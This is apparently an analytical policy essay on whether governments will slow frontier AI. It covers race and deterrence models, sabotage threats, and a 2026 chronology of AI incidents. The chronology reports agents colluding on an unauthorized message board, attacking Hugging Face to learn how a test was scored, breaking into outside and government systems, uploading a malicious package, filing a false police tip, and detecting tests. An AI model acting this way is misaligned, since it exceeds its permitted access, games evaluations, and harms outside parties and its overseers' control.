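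Even without the prospect of a decisive advantage, Aschenbrenner thinks the need to protect AI models from theft would nearly justify a government takeover. The government could still slow AI development after taking over. He pictures officials debating whether to delay a training run by three months, and a single chain of command could order that more easily than competing companies could agree to it. Such a delay would be a policy brake even if the public never heard about it. His favourite comparison is with March 2020, when the American government reacted late to Covid and then acted on an enormous scale, including by shutting down much of the country.

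The best objection is that security officials can stop a technology as well as promote it, as they did when they used export controls against Anthropic's models. The takeover may also not happen. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

### Committed money creates defenders

Even a government with no rival abroad could find AI hard to slow down once enough people depend on it. David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. A government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is clear, the technology is part of daily life and changing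 it is slow and expensive.

A technology becomes harder to control partly because other things come to depend on it. If a hospital has rebuilt its records, scheduling and staffing around an AI model, removing the model means changing all of them. Groups with an interest in keeping the technology also grow up around it and obstruct later attempts to control it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes. For AI, these groups would include investors, chip makers, data centre builders, and the workers and towns that live off them. Much of their money is already committed to AI, and they would lose it or see it sit idle if development slowed.

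Collingridge's dilemma challenges Barnett more directly than the race argument does. Barnett expects governments to learn more about the danger as AI improves and to act on what they learn. Even if they do learn, the dilemma implies that their ability to act shrinks as their knowledge grows. This differs from the pacing problem that Winter and Bullock describe. Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem, but even a fast legislature could face an industry too entrenched to change.

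AI shows some sign of both halves of the dilemma. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most governments have worried more about regulating too much than too little, as one would expect while the harms are uncertain. Many risks became apparent only after generative AI was in wide use, according to research that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reviews. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that the chance to set up effective rules might not last indefinitely.

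Some people who argue against braking have money in AI. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Sacks by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. These interests make it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the resistance comes from fear of China and how much from fear of losing money, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

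The best objection to this mechanism is that Collingridge was describing technologies already in use, while a brake on frontier AI can leave existing models available. A training ban of the kind the AI Futures Project proposes would let companies keep selling the models their customers depend on, so the hospital would have little reason to fight it. Investors who had paid for data centres because they expected much better models would have more reason to do so.

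## Why nearness to AGI could push either way

Barnett expects officials to become alarmed as AGI approaches, while Aschenbrenner expects them to want to get it before a rival does. Both could be right about the same officials at different times. Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in 2025 that a government may become less willing to slow AI when it starts to take AGI seriously, and may become more willing again only if it comes to understand the danger. He called the period in between the "AGI awakeness valley of doom".

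Futerman uses "awake" to mean roughly that officials know superintelligence is possible, treat it as a priority, and think that whoever gets it first could dominate everyone else. His curve plots how safe the world is at each level of awareness. But he argues for its shape mostly by considering which ways of slowing AI are politically feasible at each level, and he describes three of them.

### Routes around the valley

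General worries about AI can slow it even if people hardly believe in AGI. People lose work to AI or dislike what deepfakes do to their children, and politicians respond with rules that hinder AI companies. Public fears slowed nuclear power this way, as well as genetically modified crops in Europe. Futerman sees two weaknesses in this way of slowing AI. A government that believes national survival is at stake can override even strong objections at home, so public worries may no longer slow AI once officials see it as a contest with China. A coalition built around jobs may also object to the products companies sell but ignore the systems they build. A company that could no longer sell an AI accountant might keep using a much stronger system for its own research.

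Slowing AI for fear of extinction requires leaders to conclude that AI itself threatens everybody. They could then consider a treaty with China and strict limits on American developers. A warning shot could bring leaders to this view, or a president might become scared without one. But a warning shot would have this effect only if people blamed the AI. Futerman expects that if they blamed terrorists, China or careless engineering instead, supporters of faster AI development would argue that only good actors with AI can defend against bad actors with AI.

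Officials will slow AI for national security only if they see any project to build superintelligence, including their own, as a danger to the state. Futerman, who helped develop this argument for slowing down, calls it fragile. If American officials came to believe that their data centres were safe under a mountain, or that China had hidden some of its own, concern for security would push them to race.

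In the valley, officials recognize the power AGI could bring and regard China as the threat. They fear China more than AI itself, and worries about jobs no longer carry enough weight, so national security is the only remaining route to policy brakes. Warning officials about AGI can therefore backfire if they hear only about its power.

The valley is a conjecture without supporting data, and Futerman admits that "awake" combines several things. The two that seem to matter most are how powerful officials expect AGI to be and whether they think the danger comes from a rival or from the machine. The valley exists if officials come to expect powerful AGI before they come to fear the machine. That order is plausible because companies advertise what their systems can do, but officials who first took AGI seriously because of an accident might never pass through the valley.

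American policy in 2026 fits the picture only partly. Trump's talk of winning superintelligence is what one would expect in the valley. Yet Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government set on winning a race. The administration also blocked two Claude models in June over cybersecurity. Futerman considered whether fear of misuse could make security officials slow AI, and doubted it. The June block, though short, suggests that he was somewhat too pessimistic.

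### The security case for restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who holds two beliefs shared by supporters of a race should be afraid of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and care most about their own survival. The paper does not defend either belief.

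Suppose the United States starts a project that would let it disarm China. A well-informed Chinese government would see a threat to its existence and might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project finished, gambling that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways out of this danger, and each one weakens the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing towards it, and the United States has little reason to.
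- The United States might keep the project secret. But the project would need huge amounts of power, chips and staff, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold back from attacking because it expects to win. But then the race is very close, and the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety doesn't exist.

A government that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. The paper takes no position on how likely this is in general, but argues that a decisive advantage makes it likelier. Rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, so only very sudden progress would produce such an advantage, and sudden progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Losing control would also be worst with a system that can defeat any army.

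The last danger is a coup. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so they could seize power much more easily. This danger may restrain governments less than the other two do, since the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still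 support an agreement. However, the threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

The paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision, and so would new evidence that put the risk of losing control at 30%. News that China was speeding up would strengthen the case for racing. Officials close to AGI would probably receive both news that favors racing and news that favors restraint.

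Critics can also reject the premise of a decisive advantage, as Fearon does. A commentary in Lawfare argues that weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them, that AI will spread even faster, and that the competition has no end point. A government that accepted this would have less reason to race, but it would also lose most of the security case for stopping. It would need other reasons for a policy brake, such as fear of accidents.

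### Restraint by threat

Governments might also hold back because a rival threatens to wreck their work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes this form of deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country whose rival is close to superintelligence may fear that the rival will use it to dominate or will fail to control it. Either outcome could be fatal, so the country has a reason to threaten sabotage, from secretly corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. If each side expects sabotage, neither dares to race to build superintelligence.

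Sabotage by a foreign government would count as a policy brake because it is a government measure that slows development. If the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is right, this brake gets stronger as AGI approaches. MAIM's proponents wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expected MAIM to become the default as nations "wake up".

Much of the criticism is about whether governments could see enough to make the threat work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a country must be able to follow its rival's progress, and that this is harder than proponents acknowledge. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat also needs clear red lines, and security strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere.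 Companies and governments would have to hit that narrow range, on purpose or by luck. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says there must also be a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent anything smarter.

The other difficulty is that the important decision-makers must already believe in the threat for it to deter them, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making AI easier to build. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that powerful states have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that is racing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that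 national-security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies will be alarmed once it lets AI systems design their own successors.

Rendall and colleagues take an intermediate view. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States risking war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect politicians without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But they think an attack becomes much more likely if one side can see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. If so, the threat of attack would be weakest during the years when there was still time to negotiate and strongest in the last few months, when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

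Some security specialists want neither a race nor threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient to whatever AI brings, and say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. A government could therefore take AGI very seriously as a security problem without either speeding up or slowing down its development.

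### A model of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American research organization RAND built a simple model of the choice between racing and restraint. Two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which gains speed by neglecting safety. Restraint here means keeping to the baseline pace, which is milder than a pause.

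- A is the payoff to the country that reaches AGI first, and B is the payoff to the other.
- c is the cost that both countries bear when AGI arrives if either of them has accelerated. It covers such things as losing control of AGI or a war between great powers.
- x is the chance that a country gets there first if it holds back while its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

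Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. In a single round that is certain to end in AGI, one country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 70 | 58 − c |
| Accelerate | 82 − c | 70 − c |

If the rival holds back, accelerating brings a gain of 12 and a loss of c. The gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in the country's chance of winning multiplied by the value of coming first. If c is 4, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, holding back is better if the rival does too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

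They then let the game run over many rounds, because countries invest in AI for years before AGI arrives. This adds three quantities:

- p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, so 1 − p is the chance that it does.
- C is what each country earns from ordinary AI progress in a round without AGI if both hold back.
- F is what a country earns in such a round if it accelerates alone.

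If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The bracketed term is the net gain from accelerating alone if AGI arrives. The right-hand side is how much more a country earns each round by holding back with its rival than by accelerating alone. The fraction in front weights the arrival of AGI against the rounds before it. This fraction is about 0.11 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a round, and rises ninefold to 1 when the chance is 50%.

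Nearness therefore magnifies the bracketed term, whether it is positive or negative. The table uses the same A, B and x as before. In the first case, the danger is small (c = 4) and holding back earns 2 more per round before AGI. In the second, the danger is large (c = 20) and holding back earns 2 less per round.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Left side, small danger | Is mutual restraint stable? (C − F = 2) | Left side, large danger | Is mutual restraint stable? (C − F = −2) |
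|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (p = 0.9) | 0.9 | Yes | −0.9 | No |
| 20% (p = 0.8) | 2 | Tipping point | −2 | Tipping point |
| 50% (p = 0.5) | 8 | No | −8 | Yes |

If the danger is small, restraint works while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and fails when it is close, as Aschenbrenner would expect. If the danger is large, the reverse is true, which is closer to Barnett's view. This comparison applies the inequality from Abraham and colleagues but is not one of their findings. They list a low chance of AGI in each round among the things that make cooperation easier. That is correct when the bracket is positive, but when it is negative, a higher chance of AGI makes cooperation easier.

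Nearness makes no difference in two other cases. Restraint is never stable if the bracket is positive and accelerating also brings higher returns before AGI, and it is always stable if the bracket is negative and holding back brings higher returns. The distance to AGI matters only when the final prize and the everyday returns favor different choices. If accelerating earns more money before AGI, as the companies' investors presumably expect, early restraint is unstable unless governments already see a large danger, and it may or may not become stable later.

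### Why racing may persist

Mutual acceleration remains a possible outcome even when the danger is very large. Once one country has accelerated, both countries face the danger c whatever the other does, so a country that holds back gives up its even chance of winning without avoiding c. In the example, holding back loses it 12 whether c is 4, 20 or 2,000. As AGI gets closer, this loss also counts for more relative to the everyday returns. When the danger is large, nearness can therefore make both mutual restraint and mutual racing harder to leave.

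Under the single-round payoffs, a country should hold back if its confidence that its rival will do the same is above 12 divided by c. That threshold is 60% when c is 20 and 10% when c is 120. *The Manhattan Trap* claims that weak inspections would be enough, which in these terms amounts to claiming that the danger is about nine times as large as the gain from racing.

The same payoffs can produce Futerman's valley. Suppose officials at first think AGI is only a modest prize, with A at 50, and put c at 4. The bracket is −2, so they are content to hold back if the rival does. When they realize the prize is larger and raise A to 100, the bracket becomes 8 and they race. If they later raise c to 20, the bracket falls to −8 and mutual restraint is possible again. But by then the two countries are already racing, and neither gains by stopping alone. So governments that understand the danger late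 may stay in the valley unless something, such as a treaty, lets them stop together.

Countries can also deter each other from racing by threatening to race in response. Abraham and colleagues model a version of the game in which, once either country accelerates, both accelerate for good. They find that restraint can last if AGI is unlikely in any given round and mutual restraint benefits the countries more than mutual racing in the rounds before AGI. The threat weakens near AGI because few rounds are left in which to carry it out. When AGI is certain to arrive in the next round, restraint again depends only on whether c is larger than 12.

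The model keeps p fixed for the whole game. A comparison of p at 0.9 with p at 0.5 therefore describes two separate worlds, and governments that saw AGI approaching might change course in advance. The other quantities may change as well. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two of these, certainty and the size of the lead, in a model where each of two states either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

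K ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

K is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner-takes-all). P is the state's chance of winning if both pause, and σ is uncertainty about the technology.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.8 when σ is 0.2 and about 1.6 when σ is 0.1. If uncertainty halves as AGI gets closer, the perceived harm from losing control has to double to keep a mutual pause stable. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the formula, however, one state always wins, and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict. The result supports the narrower point that governments are harder to hold back when they can tell who is ahead.

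A lead makes the leading state more willing to pause and the trailing state less willing. If one state has an 88% chance of winning, with σ at 0.1, it will pause whenever its rival does, however small the harm from losing control, much as Aschenbrenner hopes. If that harm is above about 1.4, it will pause even if the rival races. The trailing state will join the pause only if the harm is above about 3.6, so between those two figures the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up.

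Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Their evidence of government action comes mainly from 2023 and 2024 and includes the executive order that Trump later revoked. Overall, their evidence shows more about what researchers and the public think than about what the governments that would have to agree think.

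### Shared beliefs and verification

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge it alike. If they don't, the less worried one decides the outcome. Suppose Washington puts c at 20 and Beijing puts it at 4. Beijing accelerates whatever Washington does. Washington would have preferred mutual restraint, but it expects this and accelerates too. The same happens if the beliefs are reversed. A joint brake therefore depends more on whether the two governments are moving towards a common view, which is partly a question about their actual talks, than on how frightened either government is by itself.

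Each country must also be able to check what the other is doing. According to research that Katzke and Futerman draw on, arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a country's other secrets. This is easiest when the forbidden technology is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody yet relies on superintelligence.

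That reasoning probably gets weaker as AGI approaches. Companies train their commercial models in the same large data centres, and the main difference between a customer's coding assistant and a step towards superintelligence may be what the owner does with it. The paper accepts that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If two governments waited until both were convinced of the danger, each might no longer be able to check whether the other had stopped.

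## Whether AI incidents lead to restraint

Barnett expects governments to tighten the rules as the danger becomes visible, and Futerman thinks a frightening incident could bring officials out of the valley he describes if they blame the AI for it. Both arguments depend partly on accidents persuading governments to act. Political scientists have studied when accidents change policy, and in 2026 AI systems broke into real organizations' computers often enough to provide a first test.

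### How a disaster turns into a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why Congress can ignore a problem for years and then suddenly act on it. He found that officials notice problems, specialists draft solutions, and elections change what politicians can gain, and that these three processes run mostly independently. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens, but too briefly for anyone to draft a serious proposal and win support for it. The people who succeed have therefore often had a proposal ready for years and have been waiting for a problem that suited it.

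In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open such windows. He described a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of worse to come, and known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Hurricanes led Congress mostly to argue about relief money, partly because no organized group was pressing for better preparation. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in March 1989 had a much larger effect. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a general oil spill law. After the spill, television showed oil on Alaska's beaches, nobody disputed whose ship it came from, and draft laws already existed. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

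By the same reasoning, an AI incident is most likely to change policy if people can see the harm, agree on what caused it, and have a proposal ready. Even then, the result might not be a policy brake, because a government can make a technology safer without slowing it down much. For example, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners pay for spills and phased in double hulls, but it didn't try to reduce the amount of oil shipped by sea.

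### COVID-19 as a practice run

In a 2022 essay called "Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much", Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that warning shots would help. Early in 2021, when a pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he had advised people worried about AI to practice by trying to make governments act sensibly on biological risks. One obvious response to the pandemic was to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

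Soares thought this should be far easier than restraining AI. Governments pay for much of the research, and few people besides the researchers have a stake in it. AI has an enormous industry behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by his account the reformers had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments couldn't manage the easier case after a real disaster, he saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI after a smaller shock. He thought anyone who disagreed had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence the next time.

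Some readers objected that COVID-19 was only one case. The US government reacted strongly to the September 11 attacks, and it acted on the Y2K bug, insecure Soviet weapons and asteroid risk before any of them caused a disaster. One reader thought a government's response depends on factors such as how sudden the harm is, whether officials feel personally threatened, and what options they already have, which is close to what Kingdon and Birkland found. A defender of Soares replied that AGI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government that handled them well could still do far too little about AI.

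Another reader described how Congress cut $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill. Its supporters had the connections to get the money into the bill, but too few voters cared about it to protect it. A proposal can therefore be ready at the right moment and still lose to other priorities. A British reader, however, had found pandemic policy surprisingly easy to influence.

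Events since then have partly contradicted Soares. In May 2025, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written new rules. The pandemic did contribute to a brake, but it took five years and a government that had embraced the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory, which made the research an obvious target. Soares was probably too pessimistic about whether governments ever respond. His conclusion about AI could still be right, because five years may be longer than the time between a serious AI incident and AGI.

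The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a different objection, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition does little damage, so some people can see it as a narrow escape and others as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People found it funny because it obviously couldn't carry out its threats, and Microsoft adjusted it until the behavior mostly stopped. Gwern expects each dismissed incident to make the next one easier to dismiss, as happens in factories and airlines before a major accident.

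Even an AI incident that causes serious harm may not lead to restraint. A campaigner for a pause on AI imagined a system that deliberately lets several thousand intensive-care patients die. The first hospital blames a power cut, the next blames a faulty update, and their lawyers look for explanations that protect the hospitals. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, most people have lost interest or no longer believe them. The campaigner concluded that the public won't recognize an incident as a warning unless it already understands the danger. This is compatible with Birkland's work, with agreement about the cause being the condition most likely to fail.

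### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

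People could blame the agents for attacking, or OpenAI for failing to contain them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), whereas Gwern's argument suggests the company would play it down. But people can agree that an incident is a warning and still disagree about what should change. Anthropic announced break-ins of its own about a week later, and both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That response would make sense if the problem was badly secured tests, but it does little about the models' tendency to try to escape.

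Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, which the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9, in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told everything was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

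Anthropic blamed the models as well as the mistake. It judged their behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to their developer's intentions, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything. Anthropic's judgment matters because Futerman had worried that people would blame terrorists, China or careless engineering instead of the AI. But the engineering had also been careless, so anyone who wanted a reassuring explanation could still blame that alone.

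AI agents also targeted government computers. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) reported one set of cases in September. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by federal agencies. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident.

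The PHP flaws of October were a different kind of incident because no AI system had misbehaved. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and its maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded only against decoy computers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.

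AI helped people find the flaws in PHP's own code in time to fix them. People who feared AI could point to how quickly attackers might now find such flaws, while those who favored faster development could answer that defenders need the best models first. The incident was a poor basis for a policy brake because there was no agreement on whether AI was the problem or the remedy.

### The September alarm

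The most prominent reaction to the incidents came on September 8, about seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Explaining what he thought the incidents meant, he wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

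Coxon was an unusually credible whistleblower. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He therefore had nothing to gain by exaggerating the power of its models, though he still owned part of OpenAI. He said the recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident, and that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. His accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested, since he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

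*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The heads of several companies called for a joint slowdown that same month. In 2022, a reader of Soares's essay had mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI developers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The events of September 2026 look a lot like that outcome. They also suggest that people had not become numb to AI incidents in the way Gwern feared, since the alarm seems to have been greater after several incidents than after the first.

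### Congress and the midterms

By mid-September, people were talking about the problem and Congress had several proposals for dealing with it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their joint bill. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither bill had a timetable for a vote, nor did Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. In the House, committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. None had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11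 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

A group of Democrats wanted to delay the recess planned until after the November 3 midterm elections so that the House could pass AI safeguards first. In an appeal quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), they said reasonable people could disagree about how to regulate AI, but not about the need for Congress to act. Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, counts 107 House Democrats who asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House left early instead.

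Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged on September 16 that the window for action before the elections was already "essentially shut". The calendar explains only part of this, because leaders can keep members in Washington if they want a vote badly enough. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also cites legislators' lack of agreement on what to do and Trump's opposition to regulation. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognized problem and proposals for addressing it but lacked the political conditions to act.

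Sanders and Casar published their bill on September 23, after the House had left. The day after Coxon's posts, Sanders had said that he shared Coxon's concerns and that the legislation would come soon, the Associated Press reported. Besides the pause on advanced development and the new federal department, the bill includes a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Researchers have already reported models that deceive people, so the ban, read literally, might cover some systems sold today. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

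Some of the most likely supporters did not fully back the proposal. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants AI safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, did not want a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Even when an incident persuades people that something must be done, they can still disagree sharply about whether to stop development, inspect it or negotiate first.

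### What the White House did

The main federal response in September was a one-page voluntary accord, which Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29. It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also promised to work on preventing their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That promise responds to the summer's break-ins, but the accord is not a policy brake because it doesn't slow AI development.

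*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's answer to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the executives were at fault, the better management that the accord relies on could seem to be enough.

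The accord does leave room for future "laws or regulations", as Basu notes. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors and set up teams to monitor model safety by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

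The strongest federal brake of the year, the June block on two Claude models, came before any of these incidents. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed his voluntary order on AI and cybersecurity because models like Mythos were exposing alarming weaknesses in software, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). No disaster had preceded either measure. Focusing events may therefore matter less than Birkland's work suggests when a few officials can act on their own authority. Congress seems more likely to need a shock because hundreds of people have to agree.

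| Event in 2026 | Who or what people blamed | Official measure by early December |
|---|---|---|
| June: hacking abilities of new Claude models | Weak safeguards and possible misuse | Federal block, lifted in under three weeks |
| July: break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents, containment and executives | Voluntary accord; a lawsuit by California |
| July to September: Anthropic's intrusions | Claude models and a configuration mistake | The same accord; questions from the European Commission |
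| September: Coxon's resignation | Companies racing one another | Bills in Congress, none passed |
| October: PHP flaws | Old code and an early leak | No known restriction on AI |

### The bills of December

As of December 4, Congress had still not passed a law to restrain frontier AI, but the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

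- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require people to keep meaningful control over AI research.

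The last of these comes closest to the training limits that the AI Futures Project wants, and Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Its weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would take effect in mid-2028, which is within the range of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for Automated Coder. Its members want aggressive slowing to have begun by that milestone.

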